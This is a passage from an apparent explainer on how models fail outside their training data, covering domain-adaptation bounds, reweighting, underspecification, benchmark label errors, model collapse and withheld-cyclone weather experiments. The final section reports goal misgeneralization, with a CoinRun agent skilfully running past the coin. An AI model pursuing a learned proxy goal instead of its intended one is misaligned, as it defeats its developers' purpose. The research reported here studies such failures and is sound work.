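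error in use ≤ error in the training situations + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on the type of model. Half of d is the largest difference, across all pairs of models of that type, between how often the two models disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single model of that type can achieve.

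Suppose a model is wrong in 2 per cent of the training situations, half the distance is 10 percentage points and the best joint error is 1 per cent. The error in use is then at most 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 per cent.

The proof follows the same arithmetic. Suppose the best joint model is wrong about 0.4 per cent of old cases and 0.6 per cent of new ones. The trained model can disagree with it on at most 2.4 per cent of old cases, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The rate of disagreement can be at most 10 points higher on new cases, or 12.4 per cent. The trained model is wrong about a new case only if it disagrees with the joint model or the joint model is wrong, so its error rate on new cases is at most 12.4 + 0.6 = 13 per cent.

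The 13 per cent is a ceiling on the error, not a forecast of it. The actual error could be 3 per cent, or even lower than in training if the new cases are easy.

Two of the three terms can be estimated before anyone knows the correct answers for the new cases. An ordinary test measures the first. To estimate the distance, developers can train a second model to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, the distance is probably small for models of that type. The best joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct answers for the new cases. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those answers to measure it would hardly need to rely on the old data. In practice, developers have to assume that some single rule works well in both settings.

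Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon product reviews, which a model had to classify as positive or negative. They trained models on reviews of other products and tested them on clothing reviews. They assumed that the best joint error was negligible, which is plausible because a model that recognised every word of praise and complaint should work for any product. The more distant the other product was from clothing, the more errors the model made. The distance was therefore useful for comparing sources of training data, but the ceiling was too high to be informative. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 50 per cent, the error rate of a coin toss. The researchers also left out the formula's allowance for estimating the distance from a sample, which would have added roughly 900 percentage points with the 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews available for each product.

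A developer can reduce the distance by training a model to discard whatever distinguishes old inputs from new ones. Zhao warns that this can raise the best joint error, because the model may need the discarded information to get the right answer. For example, if two hospitals use different scanners and also treat different diseases, a model that ignores all signs of which hospital an image came from may lose evidence about the disease.

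### When covariate shift is not enough

Under covariate shift, the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this assumption by itself does very little to guarantee successful learning.

One of their examples uses closely spaced points along a line, numbered in order. The training data contain only odd-numbered points, for which the answer is always "no". In use, the model receives only even-numbered points, for which the answer is always "yes". The correct answer for each point stays the same, so this is covariate shift. If the models are simple cut-offs that answer "yes" below some value and "no" above it, the two sets of points are also very close by the measure above. Two cut-offs give different answers only for the points between them, and any stretch of the line contains nearly the same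 fraction of the odd points as of the even points. Yet a model that has learned to answer "no" is wrong about nearly every new case.

The example is artificial, but it shows that a rule can stay the same and still give any answer at points nobody has recorded. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with a small distance is not sufficient for any learning algorithm, and neither is covariate shift combined with a small best joint error. In each case they construct a problem on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new cases wrong. A small distance and a small best joint error are sufficient together, and assuming covariate shift as well does not change the guarantee.

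### Reweighting

The usual correction for covariate shift is to count some training examples more than others. Each example x receives the weight

w(x) = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in training

The training frequency then cancels out of the weighted average, which becomes the average loss over the situations in use.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs show daytime and 100 show night, but half the images in use will show night. Each photograph is weighted by its group's share of the images in use divided by its share of the training data, so a night photograph gets a weight of 50/10 = 5 and a daytime one 50/90 = 0.56. If a model is wrong about 2 per cent of daytime images and 20 per cent of night images, its ordinary average error is 3.8 per cent. The weighted average is 11 per cent, which is the error to expect in use. Training on the weighted examples also puts more emphasis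 on reducing errors on night images, which matters most for a model too simple to fit both kinds well.

The drawback of reweighting is that the result now depends heavily on the 100 night photographs. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted photographs provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If only one of the 1,000 showed night, its weight would be 500 and the effective sample size would be 4.

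If the training data contains no night photographs, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Similarly, reweighting days between 5 and 25°C cannot produce a day at 35°C. Reweighting therefore requires that every situation in use has some chance of appearing in training. Tamang and colleagues list a similar condition for domain adaptation, the family of methods that includes reweighting. The new inputs may be shifted from the old ones but must overlap with them.

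Reweighting past examples cannot correct for concept drift, even where the old and new inputs overlap completely. It changes how much each example counts, but not the answer recorded with it. If households have replaced their heaters, giving more weight to past days at 5°C only fits the model more closely to outdated figures for energy use.

In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases, and the same correction is perfect in one and disastrous in the other. Training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The correct answer is "yes" up to 70, "no" from 70 to 90 and "yes" again above 90. The model is again a cut-off, with "yes" below it and "no" above. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 70, which is wrong only for the top tenth of inputs. Suppose that every input in use is above 90. Reweighting counts only the training examples from that range, which are all "yes",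 so it moves the cut-off to 100.

| Training method | Error in use if the answer above 90 is still "yes" | Error in use if the answer above 90 is now "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cut-off at 70) | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighted (cut-off at 100) | 0% | 100% |

The developer has the same information in both columns, namely old examples with answers and new inputs without them, and cannot tell from it whether to reweight. Only answers for new cases could show that, and a handful would be enough in an example this stark.

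Old data can become a burden when many labelled examples from the new setting are available. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues calculate the best mix of old and new examples for a setting modelled on the product reviews. Once there are 3,130 labelled new examples, minimising their bound means ignoring the old data, even if its supply is infinite.

### Many models with the same test score

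The two countries at the start of this section had identical records but different futures. Past data may also not determine which model training produces, because many models can fit the data equally well and chance then decides which one a developer gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same score on held-out test data.

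In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately.

For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 1.2 with D = 1, so both versions would fit the first weeks equally well. In the first, each patient infects three others at the start (β × D = 3), and the standard equations put the peak at about 30 per cent of the population infected at once. In the second, each patient infects only 1.2 others, and the peak is about 1.5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues show two such curves with peaks orders of magnitude apart, and they could change the forecast just by changing the algorithm's initial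 guess for D. They generated their data from the same equations they were fitting, so the form of the model was exactly right, but early case counts cannot show which pair of values is correct. Epidemiologists estimate these values by studying how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

To look for the same problem in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy on the standard test was almost identical, at 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the standard test did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

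Average accuracy on the pixelated images fell to 19.7 per cent, so most of the damage was common to all 50 copies and only a small part depended on chance. On images with altered brightness, the copies differed by 0.3 points. A larger classifier trained on far more images averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated test, with a spread of 0.8 points. In these tests, underspecification had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the weakness all the copies shared.

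Differences between models that score similarly on familiar data may matter especially in medicine, where a clinic uses one model and not the average of many. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes varied more on these images than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about equally reliable for the familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability for the new one. The study dates from 2020, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models, but the reasoning applies to any process that selects models only by their score on familiar cases.

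Sometimes the wrong model gets the better test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks reflected a doctor's judgement, using them improved the score, but they would be absent if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Retraining with different random numbers would not remove this reliance on ink. The developers would need images without ink, or some other way to stop the model from using it.

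### What makes extrapolation possible

Models can predict correctly outside their training range when something connects the new cases to the old ones. One connection is a causal mechanism that stays the same while circumstances change. Suppose a system must tell cows from camels. An animal's shape indicates its species everywhere, but the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the species in 95 per cent of photographs from one region and 70 per cent from another. An algorithm that compares the regions can detect that the link between background and species varies, and rely on shape instead, which should still work for a cow on a beach.

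Zhao describes a method built on this idea, invariant risk minimisation. It looks for features of the input for which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment. If the background matched the species in 95 per cent of photographs from both regions, the method could not detect that the background was unreliable. It therefore needs environments that differ in how often the background matches the species. Zhao also notes that in benchmark studies the coverage of the data and the way researchers chose between models could matter as much as the method.

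Symmetry can also connect new cases to past ones. If changing the input in a certain way leaves the correct answer the same, a model that ignores that change can treat a new case as a familiar one. Many image networks apply the same weights at every position, so a network that has seen cats only on the left can recognise one on the right. The symmetry has to hold for the task. Ignoring whether an image is upside down works for recognising cats but not for reading digits, because an upside-down 6 is a 9.

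Known physics can extend a prediction much further. An object dropped near the ground falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds if air resistance is negligible, so measurements from the first two seconds are enough to predict that it will have fallen 44 metres after three. The formula fails almost at once for a feather, because air resistance slows it too much. Partial knowledge can improve a forecast without making it accurate. An engineer who knew that heating switches off at 25°C would not extend the falling line beyond that point and would forecast 47.5 gigawatts for a day at 35°C. That is better than the 42.5 gigawatts predicted by extending the line, but still 10 gigawatts too low, because the engineer cannot work out from the physics of heating who owns an air conditioner.

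New cases can also be combinations of familiar parts. To add two whole numbers of any length, a person only needs to know how to add the 100 possible pairs of digits, with and without a carried 1, and to work from right to left. Those 200 cases cover infinitely many sums because digits combine in the same way in every column. But drugs can interact, so two that are each safe alone can be dangerous together.

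Even when the parts combine reliably, a model may not have learned each part separately. A model that had memorised all million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 would get full marks on any test within that range but fail on four-digit numbers.

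## Audits of training and test data, and experiments with wrong labels

People can check a dataset for mistakes by re-examining its entries. Several large audits have done this for test sets, which developers use to rank their models. Fewer people have re-examined training sets, which models learn from, so there is less evidence about mistakes in those sets.

### Errors in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they flagged a label if a model that had not trained on that example strongly predicted another class. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as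 wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers rejected 51 per cent of the flagged labels.

This method gave an average label error rate of at least 3.3 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent (15 of 10,000) in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. It was 5.8 per cent (2,916 of 50,000) in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

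These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, they disputed 16 per cent of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 per cent. In more than half of the disputed cases, the recorded label was correct, but so was a second label. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether an incomplete label counts as an error.

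In newer tests, language models must write software or solve research problems, so the marking can go wrong in more ways. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and faulty grading, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real projects. In each, a model has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one, the checks required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

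OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the rate for all 500 is probably much lower. If the engineers were right, the rate is still at least 82 in 500, or 16.4 per cent. Epoch AI, a research institute, now marks the test as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but also repeats an older estimate there that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contain errors.

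OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4 per cent), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who audited the whole set puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. OpenAI's counts also include tasks with checks so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. These lenient checks help explain how the best models could pass 80.3 per cent of the tasks when, even on OpenAI's lower count, only 72.6 per cent were sound.

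In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in this very difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to do the whole audit. It flagged major flaws in 25.7 per cent of 34,285 tasks from 168 tests, ranging from 13 per cent in mathematics to 42 per cent in tests of AI safety. That total is uncertain. An agent of this kind also checked a programming test in which the maintainers had independently fixed 21 faults. It found 14 of them, but 10 of its 24 reports did not fully match any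 of the 21. Some of those ten may have been real faults the maintainers missed.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose 3.3 per cent of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and a model gives the wrong answer in 2 per cent of cases. The test counts an error when the model is wrong and the label is right (0.02 × 0.967), and also when the model is right and the label is wrong (0.98 × 0.033). Together these make 5.2 per cent. If both are wrong they agree, and the test counts a success. For a true error rate e and a share r of flipped labels,

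measured error = r + (1 − 2r)e

Most of this model's measured error therefore comes from the labels. But as long as r is below one half, a model with a lower true error also has a lower measured error, apart from chance, so the ranking of models stays the same. For example, a model that was wrong in only 1 per cent of cases would have a measured error of 4.2 per cent.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern can make a less accurate model score higher than a more accurate one. If the 3.3 per cent of test documents with wrong labels are all memos of a certain layout labelled as letters, a model that classifies every document correctly has a measured error of 3.3 per cent, while one that has learned to call those memos letters, and makes no other mistakes, has one of zero.

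Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image models on the ImageNet photographs that workers had relabelled. NASNet-large, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The ranking on the full test hardly changed, because the relabelled photographs made up only 2.9 per cent of it. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake its larger relative ResNet-50 if that share rose to 9 per cent.

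Part of this reversal may come from how Northcutt and colleagues chose the photographs. They used ResNet-50 to flag the labels and suggest replacements, which gives an advantage to models that make similar predictions. They also could not tell whether the large models had learned the errors from training data or developers had tuned the models too closely to the test.

### Errors in training data

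*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed an entire collection, including the 320,000 documents that developers use for training. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. About 10.5 per cent of all the labels were wrong or incomplete, and the rate in the training portion was almost the same. The rate was 31 per cent for letters but only 1.5 per cent for résumés. The errors also followed a pattern, as 84 per cent of the 3,878 "letters" that received a new label were memos.

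The best reported accuracy on this collection is 98.8 per cent. If about a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a model can reach that score only by reproducing most of the errors. Two other defects make this easier. About 35 per cent of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training portion. Most pages also carry an identification code stamped during the litigation, and a program that received only features of these codes predicted the recorded category 69 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance.

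When Larson and Leach repaired all the defects and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The repairs changed the test data as well as the training data, so the gain does not show how much better the models learned.

Checking only a sample might have missed some errors. In an earlier study, the researchers examined 1,000 training documents from each category and estimated an error rate of 8.1 per cent. By the same count, the full review found 9.0 per cent, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Reviewers noticed some patterns, such as press releases filed under both news articles and presentations, only after seeing thousands of pages.

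Evidence for other training sets is weaker because models did most of the checking. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model's classifications differed from 18 per cent of the labels on 54,743 emails used to train and test spam and phishing filters, but nobody reviewed those differences by hand. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how much the error count can depend on the judge. Its method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as possible errors in the test portion of a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors, but three judges agreed on only 38.

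*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) points out that people usually check training sets less carefully than test sets, so training sets may have higher error rates. Ordinary web text is even harder to audit because it has no categories or answer key. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), factual mistakes in this text can carry over into a chatbot's answers.

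Memorisation can also hide wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) explains that a model that has memorised a wrong label predicts it with a small loss, so the entry looks correct. The paper's method examines the direction in which each example would change the model's weights, because memorisation makes that change smaller but leaves its pattern intact.

### What wrong labels do to learning

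Random errors partly average out. If an electricity meter had random errors of typically 2 gigawatts, the line fitted to its readings would be less precise, but five times as many days of readings would make up for that. If the meter read 2 gigawatts too low every day, the line would be 2 gigawatts too low however many days the record contained. A test with readings from the same meter would not reveal this error.

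If fewer than half of a set of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the measured error still rises with the true error. Given enough data, the model that does best on the flipped labels is therefore also the best on correct ones. Flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2r, so telling the models apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples. That is about 2.8 times as many if 20 per cent of labels are wrong and 100 times as many if 45 per cent are.

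Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on how well neural networks learn from data with wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of 50,000 small photographs with random ones. Their networks learned all the random labels but did no better than guessing on new photographs. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled copies for every correctly labelled digit in MNIST. Their networks still classified more than 90 per cent of new digits correctly.

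The two results are compatible. With ten possible digits, the 100 random labels for an image include about ten of each, so adding the one correct label means the correct digit appears about 11 times and every other digit about ten times. Over tens of thousands of images, a network can learn from this small difference. In the first experiment, the correct label had no such advantage, so a network could reduce its loss only by memorising. Together, the experiments show that networks can memorise individual wrong labels and can also learn a weak pattern despite them. Neither experiment tested errors as one-sided as the memos labelled as letters.

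A similar dispute now concerns language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the recorded one. Some studies reported that models learned about as well from wrong recorded answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that some were correct. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave results in mathematics 8 to 10 per cent worse than training on clean data. In a task of translating questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent.

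The harm done by a wrong recorded answer may depend on whether the model produces that answer itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that a model can produce in its own attempts from those it cannot. If no attempt matches the recorded answer, none earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If some attempts match it, training reinforces the mistake. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that noise mainly slows learning as long as the rewards still favour correct answers overall. These results do not contradict Zhu and Kang's, because the wrong answers in their experiments gave correct attempts no such advantage.

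### Missing cases

Checking entries individually can reveal wrong labels, such as a memo labelled as a letter, but not kinds of document that nobody collected. The RVL-CDIP documents all concern one industry, date from about the 1950s to 2006 and are mostly scans of paper. With every label corrected, the collection would still contain few files created on a computer. On documents from other sources, models that used only the image of the page lost 14 to 28 points of accuracy, while models that used the text lost 3 or 4. Both kinds of model had the same gap in their data, so what they learned from a document's words evidently applied to new sources better than what they learned from its appearance.

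A dataset can also contain every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, such as too few photographs taken at night. Reweighting can correct this only if developers know the real proportions, which they have to get from outside the dataset. For a hospital's patient data, they might use the admissions register.

Deleting flagged examples can remove difficult cases, just as discarding illegible handwriting does. The workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study agreed with the recorded label for 221 of the 275 images flagged in CIFAR-10, another standard test set. Elsewhere, the method flagged an unusual but correctly labelled image of an aeroplane, which showed a runway from inside the cockpit.

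### Training on a model's own output

Developers collect training data from the web, which increasingly contains text written by AI. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the previous one. After nine rounds, one language model answered a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and average performance can look normal or even improve as this happens.

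In a simplified example, a record contains 100 winter days, one of which has a severe storm, and a model generates 100 new days, each with a 1 per cent chance of such a storm. The chance that none of the new days has a storm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new days, it cannot generate storms either. For a kind of day that makes up a tenth of the record, the chance of disappearing in the first round is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

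Errors in common quantities build up too. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, the average of the original 100 days has a standard error of 0.1 gigawatts. Every round adds a new sampling error of the same size, so the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people do not delete the existing web each time a model adds to it. In their experiments, models deteriorated when generated data replaced the original data, but not when the generated data accumulated alongside it. In the example, the original 100 days then stay in the record, and so does the storm. The kth batch of 100 days makes up only 1/k of the record, so its sampling error counts for only 1/k. The variance of the average is therefore the original variance multiplied by

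1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds of generated data | Chance that storms are lost, old data replaced | Error in average demand, old data replaced | Error in average demand, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.14 GW | 0.11 GW |
| 10 | 84% | 0.33 GW | 0.12 GW |
| 100 | 98% | 1.00 GW | 0.13 GW |

The calculation assumes that the daily scatter stays at 1 gigawatt and that the models make only sampling errors. Real models make other errors too, so keeping the old data may protect them less than it does here. Keeping the old data also preserves only the rare cases that somebody recorded. If none of the original 100 days had a storm, none of the generated days would have one in any round.

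## Experiments that keep some situations out of training

A weather model trained on a record without severe storms may fail to forecast one because the record lacked them, or because severe storms are harder to forecast than ordinary weather. To separate the two explanations, researchers can remove severe storms from a record that contains them, train one model on the rest and another on the whole record, and test both on a single set of severe storms. Because the test storms are the same for both models, their difficulty cannot explain a difference in the results.

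### Tropical cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on NVIDIA's weather model FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data do not contain it. FourCastNet takes 20 variables, such as pressure and wind, from across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Using each prediction as the next input extends the forecast to several days.

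The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Sun and colleagues measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, since lower pressure goes with stronger winds. They removed every snapshot of the globe in which pressure was below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone on the five-step scale. This removed a quarter of the data.

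Having less data could by itself make a model worse, so the researchers made a control set of the same size by removing snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones and the same mix of seasons. Two more sets each lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. The researchers trained five models on each of the five sets, starting each model from different random weights.

The researchers tested the models on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, using a limit of 970 hectopascals. Each model made 51 forecasts of each cyclone from slightly different starting conditions.

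| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All (full record) | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| All (a quarter of other snapshots removed) | About the same as with the full record |
| None | Pressure barely falls below 980 hectopascals |
| None in the Western Pacific | Cyclones there strengthen, many to well below 970 |
| None in the North Atlantic | Cyclones there strengthen, many to well below 970 |

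In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. The models trained on the full record and on the control set forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and in none of their forecasts did the storm's central pressure fall to 980 hectopascals within five days. All 255 of these runs forecast a much weaker storm than the one that occurred, so they would have misled a forecaster who treated agreement between runs as a sign of confidence, as forecasters often do.

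The same thing happened across the 20 cyclones. When a forecast began a day before the cyclone crossed the 988-hectopascal mark, these models had some skill for the first day, but then the strengthening they forecast slowed sharply. When it began a day after the crossing, they forecast that the cyclone would weaken. Like the copying model in the electricity example, they stayed close to their record. A few runs reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

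Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. All the models had similar errors for global weather, for tropical weather as a whole and for cyclones of Category 1 and 2. The models trained without strong cyclones also forecast the paths of the Category 5 cyclones about as well as the others, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

A global average hides the error partly because a cyclone is small. A circle with a radius of 200 kilometres covers about 0.025 per cent of the Earth's surface. If the forecast error inside it were ten times the typical error elsewhere, the root mean squared error for the whole globe would rise by about 1.2 per cent, and only while the cyclone lasted.

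### What the models could transfer

The reduced training data still included pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, and their very low pressure often comes with light wind. Tropical cyclones instead get their energy from heat released by condensing water, and their strongest winds blow near the centre. The models therefore had examples of the right pressures, but not together with the winds and heat of a strong tropical cyclone.

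Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were much more useful. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast that every Category 5 cyclone there would strengthen. For 3 of the 13 cyclones tested there, they did about as well as the models trained on the full record. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, so a model could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. In a later article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention that other AI models could similarly forecast extreme rain that was new to one region but common elsewhere.

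Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relation. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces around a tropical cyclone nearly balance:

g × (slope of a pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, V the speed of the wind around the centre, r the distance from the centre, and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Models trained on the full record came no closer to satisfying it than models trained without strong cyclones. The full-record models therefore forecast Category 5 cyclones fairly well without having learned this part of the physics, so making a model satisfy the equation might not fix its failure on unseen cyclones.

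### How much the control rules out

The control models did well, so neither the smaller amount of data nor a different mix of seasons can explain the failure. Random differences in the starting weights are also unlikely to explain it, because there were five runs per set.

Removing the snapshots with strong cyclones also removed the weather elsewhere at those times, because each snapshot covers the whole globe. This probably mattered little, since the models' global scores did not suffer. FourCastNet also trains on short sequences, so the researchers had to drop the two snapshots before each one they removed. The models therefore had no examples of a cyclone's last twelve hours of strengthening towards 988 hectopascals, which may explain some of their poor performance near that pressure.

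A bigger limitation is that the experiment covers only one model, which dates from 2022. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was public and took much less computing power to train than its successors. They expect other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they call the wider implications speculative. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that AI weather models will fail on extremes without precedent anywhere in the world, but in the published version they say only that the models might.

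*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that newer operational models improve cyclone forecasts in several respects. But it evaluates models that were already trained, so it cannot show how well they would have done without strong cyclones in their training data.

### Generating storms beyond the record

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It presents StormGen, a model that generates possible storms so that engineers can test flood defences against them. StormGen uses hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. Given the first hours of a real storm and a few requested characteristics, such as duration and peak rainfall, it generates many different continuations.

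Tsao and colleagues removed from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall. One of them was Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then had the model generate 32 continuations for each window, starting from the real storm's initial rainfall.

Many of the storms StormGen generated lay beyond the boundary of its training data, extending towards the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 per cent of the continuations matched both its duration and its peak rainfall to within a factor of 1.25, and this share did not fall systematically for the most severe storms. By contrast, the models trained without strong cyclones produced pressures only slightly below the lowest tropical pressure in their training record, about 980 hectopascals compared with 988.

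Tsao and colleagues asked StormGen for an extreme storm, using a definition of "extreme" based on the training data, though they did not give it the withheld storm's duration or peak. A forecasting model does not get that help. Sun and colleagues' models had to predict from the weather alone that a cyclone was about to become extreme, and they failed. Similarly, a program that can generate a day of very high electricity demand on request may still forecast ordinary demand when such a day is coming.

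The gap in the data was also different because the boundary applied to combinations of storm length and rain intensity. The training data could still contain long storms with moderate rain and short storms with violent rain. Going from those to a long storm with violent rain is a smaller step than going beyond the strongest cyclone on record.

The 34.4 per cent figure is hard to judge because Tsao and colleagues give no random baseline for this test and describe no control model trained with the 96 windows included. If a program drew durations and peaks at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a range whose largest value was three times its smallest, about 16 per cent of its storms would match a storm in the middle of the range. If the largest value was only twice the smallest, about 41 per cent would match.

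For Harvey they used a harder starting point, a single hour of rain from around the time the hurricane reached land. The 64 continuations lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours for the available record of Harvey, and brought rain in repeated bursts, as the real storm did. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median continuation delivered 268 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. This was 60 per cent more than the reference figure of 168, which still lay within the range of the continuations. Tsao and colleagues do not specify which characteristics they requested for this run. They acknowledge that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, which could itself bring the output closer to the right answer in a test on unusually severe storms.

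Parts of the preprint also look unfinished. Its test of whether extra storms improve a short flood record uses altered versions of past storms instead of StormGen's output. The reported improvement is 60 to 76 per cent in the introduction but 72.4 to 96.6 per cent in the later section. The test on withheld storms is separate, but it is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment until other researchers repeat it.

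### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In the weather experiments, a model either produced the extreme event or fell short of it. A model can also fail by keeping all its skill in a new situation but using it for the wrong purpose. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a video game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm makes those that led to a reward more likely.

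In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. A computer generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

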